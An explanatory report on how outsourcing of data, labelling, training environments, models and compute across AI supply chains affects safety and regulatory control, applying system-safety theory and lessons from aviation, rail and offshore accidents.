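# Outsourcing and organisational dependencies in AI development: their effect on safety and regulatory control

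## Who builds an AI system, and what is outsourced?

Outsourcing in AI development means having outside organisations do part of the work of building, testing or running an AI system. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues observed in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that most modern AI systems no longer come entirely from a single organisation. A company may sell a product under its own name but license the model from a second company, rent computers from a third and pay several others for data. This matters for safety because the company selling the product has to answer for behaviour that other organisations' choices helped to produce. It also complicates regulation, because an inspector who questions that company may need answers from firms the company has never dealt with, some of them abroad.

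### The terms, with an example

Suppose a hypothetical but typical firm sells a tool that listens to doctors' consultations and drafts the notes for patients' records. A large AI company, not the seller, trained the language model inside the tool. That company trained the model for general use, runs it on its own servers and charges for access. A model of this kind is called a *base model*. A contractor then *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Two hospitals supplied recordings of real consultations for that dataset, and a labelling firm marked which words in the transcripts name a drug, a dose or an allergy. The labelling firm was short of staff, so it passed some of the transcripts to a smaller firm abroad, with which the seller has no contract.

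The seller is the *releasing organisation*, which puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. The AI company, the contractor, the hospitals and both labelling firms are *suppliers*. They provide *components*, which include parts of the finished product, such as the base model, and things used only to make it, such as the recordings, the labels or a test.

*Upstream* and *downstream* describe the direction of supply. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. An organisation can be both. The contractor, for example, is downstream of the AI company and upstream of the medical firm. All the organisations and components together make up the *AI supply chain*, although it is more like a network than a single chain. OpenAI buys data from some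 companies and sells models to others. Supply can also be circular, as when a developer uses data from users of its current model to improve the next one.

*Outsourcing* is having an outside organisation do work that the releasing organisation did or could do itself. The medical firm could probably have labelled its own transcripts, but it could hardly have trained a base model, so licensing one is closer to an ordinary purchase. The difference matters little for safety, because in both cases the firm depends on choices that outsiders made. A supplier that hands part of its job to another firm is *subcontracting*, and when each supplier passes work on to the next, the contracts *cascade*. Each firm in a cascade normally has a contract only with the firms directly before and after it.

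Hopkins and colleagues use a similar medical app, with a model company, an app developer and two hospitals, and add that many others may contribute computing power, earlier datasets and services. The list of parts grows further if it includes what the system uses while running. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, list the parts of a meeting summariser: the base model and its training data, the inputs to fine-tuning, any documents the system looks up, the standing instructions that accompany each request, and the surrounding software. They consider a case where the summary of a doctor's appointment contains invented test results, and suggest that datasets with outdated textbooks or medical-themed fiction could have contributed. In the example above, such books could be in the AI company's training data, which the medical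 firm has never seen.

### From in-house work to base models

Hopkins and colleagues describe how machine learning began in-house, with a single organisation, often a single researcher, collecting the data and choosing, training and evaluating the model. Data work was outsourced first, because collecting, labelling and cleaning thousands or millions of examples is expensive. Researchers could avoid that expense by using public datasets such as WordNet for the relations between words, MNIST for handwritten digits and ImageNet for labelled photographs. Commercial services followed, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks where anyone could pay a crowd of workers to label data.

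Companies began to outsource training somewhat later. Researchers found that they could adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training one from scratch, and companies began to sell training, fine-tuning and access to finished models as services. Outsourcing accelerated after 2022, as base models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini became good enough at general tasks for businesses that could not train their own to build products on them. These businesses then depended on the companies that supplied the models.

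### Data and labels

In 2026, developers still gather much of their raw data themselves, from the web or from their own users, but even then other parties are involved. Sheh and Geappen distinguish the people who create data from those who host it, those who define a collection and those who train on it. A host may not know that its pages belong to a dataset, and the compiler of a dataset may never store the material. One party can therefore supply another with a file, a list of what belongs in the collection, or a licence to a live feed, as in OpenAI's agreement with the discussion site Reddit. Cen and colleagues trace that agreement through 26 documents, from its announcement in May 2024 to a press report of September 2026 that put its value at around $70 million and its expected expiry in 2027.

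Labelling has been outsourced for longer than any other stage, and subcontracting cascades are easiest to find there. Technology companies in the northern hemisphere typically send the work to poorer countries, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026). Some of the workers there have jobs with companies or call centres, but most find tasks on platforms such as Appen and ClickWorker, which treat them as independent providers. Elsewhere the work passes through more firms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces it from African centres to North American and European outsourcing companies, and from those to the technology companies that build the AI applications. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that platforms hire for one-off assignments without lasting commitments. The developer that receives the labels may therefore find it hard to go back to the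 person who chose them.

Training newer models takes more than simple labels, and developers now also buy the judgement of professionals. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She is one of tens of thousands of experts under contract with Mercor, a company that manages such work for the large AI developers. Chiao questions a model as a patient or a doctor would, and rewrites answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric, a marking scheme they write after consulting others in their field. The developer receives the rubrics, grades and corrected answers. It therefore relies on someone outside the company to decide what counts as a safe medical answer, and its own engineers may be unable to check that decision.

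### Reinforcement-learning environments

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, in which a model learns by trial and error. The market for these environments is young. The best account of it is by Barber and Denain, who heard from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers and wrote in early 2026 for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. The environment itself consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings they affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the attempt. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. The seller often delivers all of this as a container, a software package that holds everything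 it needs to run.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives an example where grading is harder. A developer wants its model to make good slides, so a vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint and supplies a rubric that determines which slide decks earn a reward. The vendor might hire management consultants and professional designers to write the rubric. The developer's model will then learn to make whatever slides the rubric rewards.

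Barber and Denain found that training environments are built by specialised start-ups, data-labelling companies that have expanded into them, the developers' own teams, and software companies that know their own products best. The first two groups are merging in places. The data supplier Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). At Scale AI, another data supplier, reinforcement learning grew from probably less than a quarter of the training work to more than half within about six months, a company executive told Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026).

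Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds and reuses them for later models. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as an ordinary one. A buyer without an exclusive deal may be training on the same environments as its competitors, and a faulty grader would then affect all of their models in the same way.

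Several developers build their training environments largely without vendors. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the Chinese developer's training infrastructure, calls building environments by hand at the necessary scale impractical. DeepSeek has its own AI agents build them under internal rules, and an internal platform checks their quality. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained in 147 environments. Its developers made most of these themselves and took many others from open sources, which needed significant work before the model could learn from them. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a third approach, an open registry where outside contributors publish environments as self-contained packages that anyone can reuse. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", so the growth of vendors does not mean that developers are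 steadily outsourcing more of this work.

### Models, computers and tests

A handful of well-resourced organisations make the most advanced base models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways these organisations distribute their models: some publish complete models, some sell restricted access, and some form exclusive partnerships. A customer with a complete model can keep a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produced. A customer with restricted access, such as the medical firm, can only send requests and receive answers.

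Computing power comes mostly from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out time on their machines and buy their chips from designers such as NVIDIA. The same companies often host the finished system, keeping it running for its users, and the host need not be the organisation that made the model. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft cloud licence, on Microsoft's servers and under Microsoft's terms.

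The company that wants a specialised product usually fine-tunes the model itself or hires a contractor to do it. A company that hires a contractor receives the fine-tuned model, or access to it, but does not automatically receive the training examples or a record of the versions that the contractor tried and rejected.

Organisations that release AI systems do some testing in-house and buy some from outside. They may receive a set of test tasks to run themselves, or a report of results from an outside evaluator. An employee of a start-up that sells training environments told Barber and Denain that customers also order environments for benchmarking, though orders for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common. A developer could therefore buy the environments for training a model and for testing it from the same vendor.

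### Why organisations outsource

The most obvious reasons to outsource are cost and specialisation. A company that prepares data or runs data centres for many customers gets better at it than any one customer would, and can charge less than the customer would spend doing the work itself. Hopkins and colleagues regard the division of AI development among specialised firms as a natural shift and a sign of healthy growth, and say it is not inherently harmful.

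Developers outsource data work partly for speed. The data companies keep large pools of contractors, and one founder said their main selling point was that they could staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Outsourcing also gives developers access to a wider range of expertise. No AI company is likely to keep specialists in medicine, law, comedy and wine on its permanent staff, but Mercor covers all of these subjects and others. Chiao told Gold that she took the work to make sure medical answers are accurate and safe, and a developer that kept everything in-house would not have had her help.

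Independence is another reason to outsource, mainly for testing. Outside testers don't necessarily share the builders' assumptions about a system or their usual desire to see it released.

Developers also have reasons to keep work in-house. Barber and Denain list vendors' profit margins, the wish to keep training priorities secret, and developers' existing expertise in fields such as AI research. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* takes a harsher view of the savings from outsourcing, arguing that it lets AI producers benefit from data workers while avoiding any responsibility to manage them, supervise them or set their wages. Both this criticism and the account of outsourcing as healthy specialisation can be true of the same contract. The labels are cheap partly because the buyer does not supervise the labellers, which also means the buyer knows less about how they did the work.

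### A map of the industry

Until recently, the evidence on who supplies whom consisted mostly of case studies and maps of single platforms. Cen and colleagues have tried to chart the whole network. They began with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals, investments and similar ties, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between pairs of organisations from the more than 13,000 resulting documents. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

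The second figure counts a link once for each month in which a document reports it, so a long and newsworthy relationship counts many times. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, appear together in all 48 months. The data contained 20,228 distinct pairs of organisations before the last filtering step, so the final network contains at most that many.

To test the extraction, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen links with their sources. Forty-five had the correct title, both names, link type and status. The researchers could not check four because a page had disappeared, had changed or was in Russian. The remaining link listed a completed investment as proposed. This is a good result for an automated method, but the sample includes kinds of link that the filter later removes, such as competition between two firms, so it does not test exactly the network that the analysis uses. Although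 the check can detect false links, it does not measure how many real ones are missing.

Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links, in that order. The ranking changes when organisations are scored by how far upstream they are in supply relationships. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC then comes first, ahead of other chip and data-centre companies, while government bodies and corporate customers such as Uber are at the bottom.

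The researchers looked for chokepoints, places where a few organisations control the flow of something many others need. They used an algorithm to sort the network into clusters of organisations with many shared connections, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. The table lists the organisations with the most outside partners. It also shows how concentrated the links are, measured as the share of company-to-company links that belongs to the best-connected tenth of companies.

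| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the top tenth | Most partners outside own cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | Google (574), OpenAI (496) |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | NVIDIA (165), AMD (48) |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | Google (67), OpenAI (40) |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | OpenAI (213), Google (177) |

Cen and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these few companies. This is persuasive for NVIDIA, given its lead over the runner-up in computing. But the method counts reported partners, so it cannot measure how hard a supplier would be to replace. TSMC ranks only eighth in computing by this measure, with 27 partners outside its cluster, yet Sheh and Geappen cite NVIDIA's reliance on it as a clear example of a single point of failure. A partner count will tend to miss chokepoints with few customers, which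 can be as dangerous as those with many.

### What public documents leave out

The map relies on English-language material that companies and journalists chose to publish, on pages that a search engine could find and a program could read. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the resulting limits. Private deals are missing, famous firms are overrepresented, and some of the evidence comes from press releases that favour their issuers. About 80% of the links rest on a single document. Where several documents cover the same event, they can disagree widely. In February 2026, for example, NVIDIA was investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI according to one report and was close to a deal for roughly $20 billion according to another.

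The gaps are probably worst at the stages with the most subcontracting. None of the ten leading organisations in the data part of the map is a specialist labelling firm. This is partly due to the choice of starting companies, and the secrecy that *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* describes may also contribute. The size of the trade is uncertain too. Gold quotes an analyst's estimate of at least $17 billion in early 2026 for the business of training models with experts. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* cites a market study that put human data services at $3.77 billion in 2024 and projected that they would not reach $17.10 billion until 2030. Either the two estimates count different things or one of them is badly wrong.

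Public documents also record that a relationship exists but say very little about its terms, such as what the supplier promised, what the buyer may inspect, and whether the supplier may subcontract. If the medical firm were real, a press release might announce its agreement with the AI company, and a local newspaper might mention the hospitals. Almost certainly, no public document would mention the foreign firm that labelled some of the transcripts.

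## What must an organisation be able to do to keep a bought component safe?

A system built from bought parts can be unsafe even if each part passes its checks, because problems can arise from how the parts work together. System safety, the engineering field that studies how accidents arise from whole organisations, grew out of such cases. American aerospace engineers pioneered it in the 1950s while building military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, recounts that the standard methods of the time missed these problems, and that many losses and near misses followed.

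### Hazards and safety constraints

Leveson separates safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, which an engineer can measure by testing it alone. Whether it is safe depends on where it is used, so an inspector who has only the part cannot tell how it should behave. In one of Leveson's examples, an automatic door in a building should open whenever someone asks, because people may need to escape from a fire, but the same behaviour would be dangerous on a moving train.

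Leveson defines a *hazard* as a system state that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The definition excludes states the system must be in to do its job. Aircraft have to fly, so two aircraft being in the air is not a hazard, but their being closer together than the minimum separation is. For the medical-notes tool, the accident would be harm to a patient, and one hazard would be a record that lists the wrong current medicines. Whether harm follows depends on things outside the tool, such as whether another doctor relies on the record.

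A *safety constraint* is a condition that a system must never violate if accidents are to be prevented. Engineers start with a hazard of the whole system, write a constraint that rules it out, and then divide that constraint among the components. For the notes, the constraint might be that a medicine appears as current only if the patient should still be taking it. Engineers would then write narrower constraints for the labels, the fine-tuning and the screen where the doctor approves the note.

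Leveson insists that this works only from the top down, because nobody can find a system's hazards by looking at its components one by one. Leveson does not apply the point to outsourced data work, but it seems to follow that a labelling firm that has never seen the finished tool cannot work out what its labels need to prevent. The releasing organisation has to work that out and tell the firm.

Leveson also warns that when existing systems are combined, the constraints that kept each one safe in its original setting may not control the hazards of the combination. This fits a product built on a base model fairly well, since the AI company trained the model for general use, not for hospital records.

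### Contractors in the safety control structure

The *safety control structure* consists of the people, organisations and technical controls that enforce the constraints. Leveson draws it as a hierarchy, with legislators and regulators at the top, then company management, individual projects, and finally the operators and machines. Orders, standards and resources pass down the hierarchy, while test results, audits and incident reports pass back up. Control can fail at any level because someone gave a bad order, those below ignored a good one, or reports of the problem never reached those above.

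Leveson treats contractors as part of this structure. The customer generally defines which losses count as accidents and may impose a safety policy on the contractor. For the Aegis weapon system, the US Navy chaired a safety working group in which the main contractor's head of system safety was a permanent member. According to Leveson, such supervision can fail because the supervisors get too close to the project to be objective or become too distant to know what is happening.

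Leveson's most detailed example of successful supervision is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It involves about 40,000 people, many of whom work for private contractors. The Navy writes its safety requirements into contracts for design, construction, overhaul and spare parts. Contractors inspect their own work, government staff based locally inspect it again and witness the critical steps, and Navy headquarters audits the result. The Navy will not certify a submarine without independently verifiable evidence for every piece of work, even if the contractor did the job well. When Leveson wrote, the Navy had lost no certified submarine since the programme began in 1963.

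So large-scale outsourcing can be compatible with a very good safety record. But the Navy is a powerful customer that kept the right to specify, inspect and refuse the work. A small medical firm that licenses a model from a large AI company is unlikely to get similar terms.

### Four conditions for control

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. Leveson and Dobbe both centre their work on four conditions that a controller must meet, whether it is a person, a machine or an organisation.

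- **Goal:** the controller has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
- **Action:** the controller can affect the state of the system.
- **Observability:** the controller can find out the state of the system through feedback, observation and measurement.
- **Model:** the controller has a model of the process it controls. Dobbe adds that a human controller should also have a model of how the AI techniques behave.

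A thermostat meets all four conditions. Its goal is the temperature on the dial, it can switch on the heating, it has a sensor, and its model consists of the current temperature, the desired one and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. The manager of an oil refinery needs a much larger model that covers safety equipment upkeep, staff training and how closely people follow the rules.

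Dobbe uses the conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. In Dobbe's reading, the system used illegitimate inputs to influence decisions, had no safeguards, and did not represent how a false accusation affects a family. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included those effects in their model of the process, they would have seen the need for a proper way to contest the decision.

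Accidents often happen when the controller's model, or *process model*, does not match the process. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port believing that the car deck doors were shut. Leveson lists four kinds of error that can follow from a mismatch. Suppose the medical firm wrongly believes that its tool leaves discontinued medicines out of the list. It might take an unsafe action, such as telling doctors that they need not check the list. It might fail to take a necessary one, such as warning the hospitals. It might issue the warning too late, when thousands of records already contain the error. Or it might stop a useful control too soon, such as by ending manual checks after a good first month.

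A process model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or misleading. Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator light showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position, so operators believed the valve was shut when it had stuck open. A supplier's accuracy report could similarly mislead a buyer if it shows only that the labellers followed their instructions, when the buyer needs to know whether those instructions lead to safe notes.

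### What the medical firm can control

Neither Leveson nor Dobbe applies the four conditions to a chain of AI suppliers. Dobbe comes closest, proposing that safety analysis cover organisational dependencies, including contracts for bundled cloud services, but treats how to do this as an open problem. The analysis of the medical firm is therefore an inference from their work. It also depends on the contracts. The table assumes that the firm pays for access to the base model, receives the fine-tuned version without its training records, and allows the labelling firm to subcontract.

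| Component | What the firm can specify | What it can change | What it can see | What it can understand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Very little, since the model already exists | Its own instructions to the model, or the choice of model | Answers to its own requests | General behaviour, from tests and the AI company's documents |
| Fine-tuning | The task and the acceptance test | It can order another round | The final model's answers, but not the training examples or rejected versions | What the contractor explains |
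| Hospital recordings | The number, format and kind of consultation | It can reject or replace recordings | The recordings, but not what the hospitals left out | A good deal, if it employs clinicians |
| Labels from the main firm | The instructions and an accuracy target | It can order corrections | The finished labels | The result, but not how labellers settled doubtful cases |
| Labels from the subcontractor | Only what the main firm passes on | Only what the main firm agrees to pass on | The finished labels, with no sign of who made them | Nothing about how the work was done |

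The firm meets the goal condition best, because it can always decide what a note must never contain, although it may fail to get that requirement into every contract. Its power to act is more limited. It can withdraw the tool, change suppliers, add an automatic check or make doctors approve every note, but none of these measures would repair the base model.

For the labels and the fine-tuning, observability fails first. If the two labelling firms read the instructions differently, the medical firm has the right to order corrections but does not know they are needed. Its process model then fails too, because it still pictures the labelling as it did when it signed the contract. With the base model, however, the firm lacks both inside access and the power to make repairs from the first day. I expect poor observability to be more dangerous than the inability to make repairs.

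A firm learns that it cannot change something as soon as it tries, but it gets no warning of a problem it cannot see.

Better contracts would not entirely solve this, because people must also be willing to give feedback. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that contracting out work creates new conflicts between goals because there is great pressure to maintain supplier relationships. They quote an analysis of the US space agency NASA, according to which contractors' staff found it harder to report bad news when their employer could lose a major customer. A worker at the foreign labelling firm could face that pressure twice, because their employer depends on the main labelling firm, which depends on the seller.

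### A hazard with no breach of contract

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and start taking apixaban, another blood thinner. The hospitals delivered their recordings in the agreed format, and many contain instructions like this. The labelling contract requires labellers to mark every word that names a drug, a dose or an allergy. They correctly mark "warfarin" and "apixaban", and leave "stop" unmarked because it names none of these.

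The contractor has agreed to train the model to put every marked drug into the list of medicines. The acceptance test counts how many of those drugs appear in the list, and the fine-tuned model passes easily. The AI company keeps the base model running as promised. The finished note lists both blood thinners as current. If the doctor approves it in a hurry and a colleague later renews both prescriptions, the patient will be taking both drugs and could bleed dangerously.

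Every supplier has met its contract, but the medical firm never wrote down the constraint that a discontinued drug must not appear as current. The base model may even have handled the word "stop" correctly until fine-tuning trained it to list every marked drug. Dulac and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in similar terms: its landing legs and software both performed correctly, but the designers had not accounted for every interaction between them.

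An in-house team could have made the same mistake, so it matters how much outsourcing adds to the risk. Dobbe claims that most serious software problems relate to outsourcing, because it adds steps of communication between the people who understand the setting and the people who write the program. In support, Dobbe quotes a passage in which Leveson attributes nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The passage does not mention outsourcing, so it is good evidence that requirements matter, but not that outsourcing is the main reason they go wrong.

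The mechanism is still plausible. A labeller who reads "stop the warfarin" may well wonder whether to mark it. An in-house labeller could ask a clinician, but a subcontractor's question would have to pass through the main labelling firm before it reached the seller, and a labeller with a quota to meet may just follow the instructions. The medical firm could also catch this particular error without access to its suppliers, by testing the finished tool on consultations in which a doctor stops a drug, but only if it had thought of the hazard beforehand.

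### Would building everything in-house be any better?

A sceptic could reply that the real problem is the technology. Even a company that collects its own data and trains its own model cannot fully explain the model's answers, so it also lacks an adequate process model. This objection has some support in Dobbe's chapter, where Dobbe describes large language models as unsafe by design because they are complex and flexible and because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. That criticism also applies to models that companies build themselves.

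The objection is right that the AI model is opaque, but Leveson's standard is less demanding. Leveson accepts that no process model is ever complete, and requires only that it be complete enough that a controller who relies on it does not violate a safety constraint. The medical firm therefore needs to know whether the tool keeps discontinued drugs off the list and when it fails to, but not what each of the AI model's weights does. It may be impossible to establish even this much for every accent, phrase and interruption in a real clinic, but it is a much more modest aim than understanding the whole AI model.

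The better answer to the sceptic is that outsourcing takes away access and authority, in addition to the existing opacity. Neither Leveson nor Dobbe makes this comparison, but it follows from their conditions. If a hospital reported the warfarin error to two companies with identical tools, one of which had built everything itself, neither could find the fault by reading the weights. The in-house developer could search its training examples for discontinued drugs, notice that the labels don't account for the word "stop", rewrite the labelling instructions, retrain the model and compare the two versions. The medical firm could reproduce the error, but would have to ask the contractor for training examples that the contract may not cover, and the labelling firm for new labels, some of which would come from a company it has never heard of. If the fault were in the base model, the medical firm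 could only report the problem, work around it or switch to another model.

Access is useful only when a fault leaves a trace that people can find, which is more likely with a labelling rule than with something the base model picked up from a vast amount of text. Departments of a single company can also lose track of each other. Leveson cites a steelworks where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. According to the account Leveson cites, the risk grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their common manager. A large AI company may have many such levels, while the medical firm and its suppliers have no common manager.

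Expertise can also be a reason to buy. If the medical firm trained its own base model, it would have full access to the model and full authority over it, but would probably understand it less well than a large AI company understands its own models. Outsourcing can therefore leave a component to people who understand it better, while separating them from the people who know how doctors will use it.

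## What have other hazardous industries learned about outsourcing, and does it apply to AI?

Airlines, railways, chemical companies and oil producers contracted out dangerous work long before AI developers began buying data and models. Investigators have examined several of the accidents that followed, and researchers have looked for patterns across industries. Some of the problems they found are likely to recur in AI development, but others depend on conditions that don't apply to AI suppliers and their customers.

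### The crash of ValuJet flight 592

On 11 May 1996 a passenger jet belonging to the American airline ValuJet caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started in a cargo hold that contained five boxes of old oxygen generators. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed the generators from other ValuJet aircraft and was returning them to the airline. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) interviewed the people involved and reconstructed the events in its report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997).

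An oxygen generator is a steel cylinder that supplies oxygen to passengers' emergency masks. When a passenger pulls on a mask, a cord pulls out a pin, and a spring-loaded striker hits a small explosive charge. This starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen. The reaction also heats the cylinder to around 250 °C, so anyone who removes an unused generator should put a safety cap over the charge to stop the striker from setting it off.

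ValuJet had bought three used aircraft and sent them to SabreTech's Miami workshop. On two of them most of the generators had passed their 12-year service life, so the airline told SabreTech to replace them all. It supplied a work card that listed the steps, including fitting safety caps, but omitted the last step in the manufacturer's manual, on storage and disposal. According to the manual, which SabreTech also had, mechanics should set off every unused generator before disposing of it. Alaska Airlines had put a similar instruction on its own card for the same job.

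The Miami workshop had never done this job and had no safety caps in stock. SabreTech considered the contract to require ValuJet to supply them. One mechanic said a supervisor had told him there were none, but the supervisor denied that anyone had mentioned caps. An inspector said he knew the generators needed them, but signed off the work after a lead mechanic assured him that the parts department would deal with it. Mechanics reported that only about six of the roughly 144 generators SabreTech removed had already gone off.

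The contract also required SabreTech to credit ValuJet $2,500 for each day that an aircraft was late, and SabreTech's managers ordered all maintenance staff to work seven days a week until the three aircraft had left. Seventy-two people worked on the generator task, and the company had no system for tracking who had done what on each shift. The two mechanics who signed the work cards said they had concentrated on whether the aircraft were fit to fly. That check did not cover the old generators because they had been removed from the aircraft.

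ValuJet did supervise SabreTech. It had audited SabreTech in detail three months before the crash and assigned three technical representatives to the workshop. One of them said he had noticed generators without caps, warned the mechanics that they were dangerous, and repeatedly asked staff to move a box of them away from the aircraft. The box stayed there for about three weeks, and he did not know where it went afterwards. An inspector, a supervisor and a project manager at SabreTech denied that he had spoken to them.

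The boxes ended up on the floor of the shipping area. The director of logistics told his staff to clear the floor because a potential customer was coming to inspect the workshop. A stock clerk offered to pack the boxes and ship them to ValuJet in Atlanta. The generators had green tags, which meant "repairable" in SabreTech's system, but the clerk thought green meant unserviceable and assumed the cylinders were empty. At his request, a colleague wrote "Oxy Cannisters" and "Empty" on the shipping ticket. ValuJet had put off arranging a visit to sort through its removed parts until 13 May, two days after the crash.

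ValuJet had a policy against carrying hazardous materials and had trained its own loading staff to recognise them. Neither company had given SabreTech's staff similar training, and SabreTech's president testified that his company did not know what ValuJet was willing to carry. SabreTech's case shows that a company that outsources expertise still needs staff who can recognise when to use it. SabreTech had outsourced the packing of hazardous goods to a specialist firm, which the clerk was free to call, but he would first have had to realise that the boxes were hazardous.

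The NTSB named three probable causes: SabreTech failed to prepare, pack and identify the generators properly; ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance; and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, spoke of failure "up and down the line", Lopez reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

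The contract made this accident more likely in ways that an in-house arrangement probably would not have. It left the two companies with no shared understanding of who would provide the caps, it penalised delay, and it gave SabreTech a customer to whom it could return dangerous waste. An airline's own workshop could also have mislabelled a box. Even under this contract, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*, an analysis by an aviation consultancy, SabreTech might have handled the generators correctly if ValuJet had made sure that the contractor's staff knew ValuJet's policy and could recognise hazardous materials.

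### Toulouse, Hatfield and Deepwater Horizon

After an explosion at the AZF chemical factory in Toulouse, France, in 2001, the official commission of inquiry made a more radical proposal: a ban on multi-tier contracting at sites with major hazards. The commission had found that complex chains of contractors and subcontractors were a critical factor, according to *Contracting and Safety* (Hayes and Tillement, 2022).

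A factory could still hire contractors under such a ban, but the contractors would have to do the work themselves. The factory would then know which companies were on its site and could instruct each of them directly. A ban would not have prevented the crash of flight 592, however, because ValuJet had a direct contract with SabreTech and had its own representatives in the workshop. Shorter chains offer fewer opportunities for misunderstanding, but one can still arise between two companies that deal directly.

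British railways had a different problem. The system had become too complicated to act quickly. *Factors influencing the safe management of contractors on major hazard installations* (Beale, 2003) describes how one company ran the trains, a second leased them out, a third managed the track, a fourth inspected it and a fifth repaired it once the third had approved the work. In October 2000 a rail failed at Hatfield, north of London, causing a derailment that killed several people. Beale lists delays in responding to known problems among the causes. *Safety risk factors in two different types of routine outsourced work* (Pilbeam, Denyer and Doherty, 2020) reports that Railtrack, which managed the track, had also failed to monitor its contractor's maintenance schedule adequately.

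*The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents* (Milch and Laumann, 2019) summarises the findings of the chief counsel to the US commission of inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a 2010 oil-well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The counsel found that managers had not properly followed up contractors' work and competence, and that individual companies and units had kept important information from people who needed it, which led to badly flawed decisions.

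### How contracts create risks

Individual accidents cannot show which of these problems are common, so researchers have also reviewed the wider literature. Thommesen, Andersen and colleagues searched two large databases for *A survey of the literature on challenges to safety posed by outsourcing* (2011). Milch and Laumann published a review of safety-critical industries in 2016 and summarise it in their later paper. Pilbeam and colleagues used database searches and earlier reviews.

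| Review | Evidence | Groups of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thommesen and colleagues | 133 records, of which they read 46 in full and judged 33 central | Contract management; contractors' staff; small subcontractors; safety management across company boundaries; regulation |
| Milch and Laumann, 2016 review | Empirical studies of work that involves several organisations and could lead to a major accident | Economic pressure; disorganisation; dilution of competence; organisational differences |
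| Pilbeam and colleagues | 50 empirical studies, 33 of them mainly about contracts between firms | Economic and reward pressure; disorganisation; regulatory failure |

The categories overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Pilbeam and colleagues took some of their studies from Milch and Laumann's review, and several of the same papers appear in the survey by Thommesen and colleagues.

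Economic pressure arises because a buyer can measure price and speed more easily than safety. Thommesen and colleagues explain that the buyer struggles to specify how much safety it wants, the contractor struggles to understand what the buyer expects, and the buyer struggles to check what it has received. The cheapest bid may be cheap because the contractor plans to spend less on training or equipment. Once work begins, penalties for delay give the contractor another reason to put less into safety. Investment in safety also tends to take many years to pay off, so a contractor with a short contract may never benefit.

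This kind of pressure can affect what people report as well as how they work. Pilbeam and colleagues found that contractors under-reported incidents, often because they had short contracts that needed frequent renewal. They also suggest that the pressure falls on individual workers because a firm can pass its economic risks down to its contractors, who can pass them to theirs, until they reach a worker who has nobody left to pass them to. But no firm can pass on the job of coordinating with its own contractor. For routine tasks outside the client's main business, the studies fit this explanation, since pressure dominates in contracts with individuals and disorganisation dominates in contracts between firms.

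Disorganisation means that the companies involved do not know who is doing what, or who is responsible for it, as with the missing safety caps. The obvious remedy is to write the responsibilities down, but this can limit what contractors can change. Thommesen and colleagues cite public buyers who reduced the contractor's authority to make improvements by adding detailed safety requirements to their contracts. A contractor who sees a safer way of working may then have no right to adopt it.

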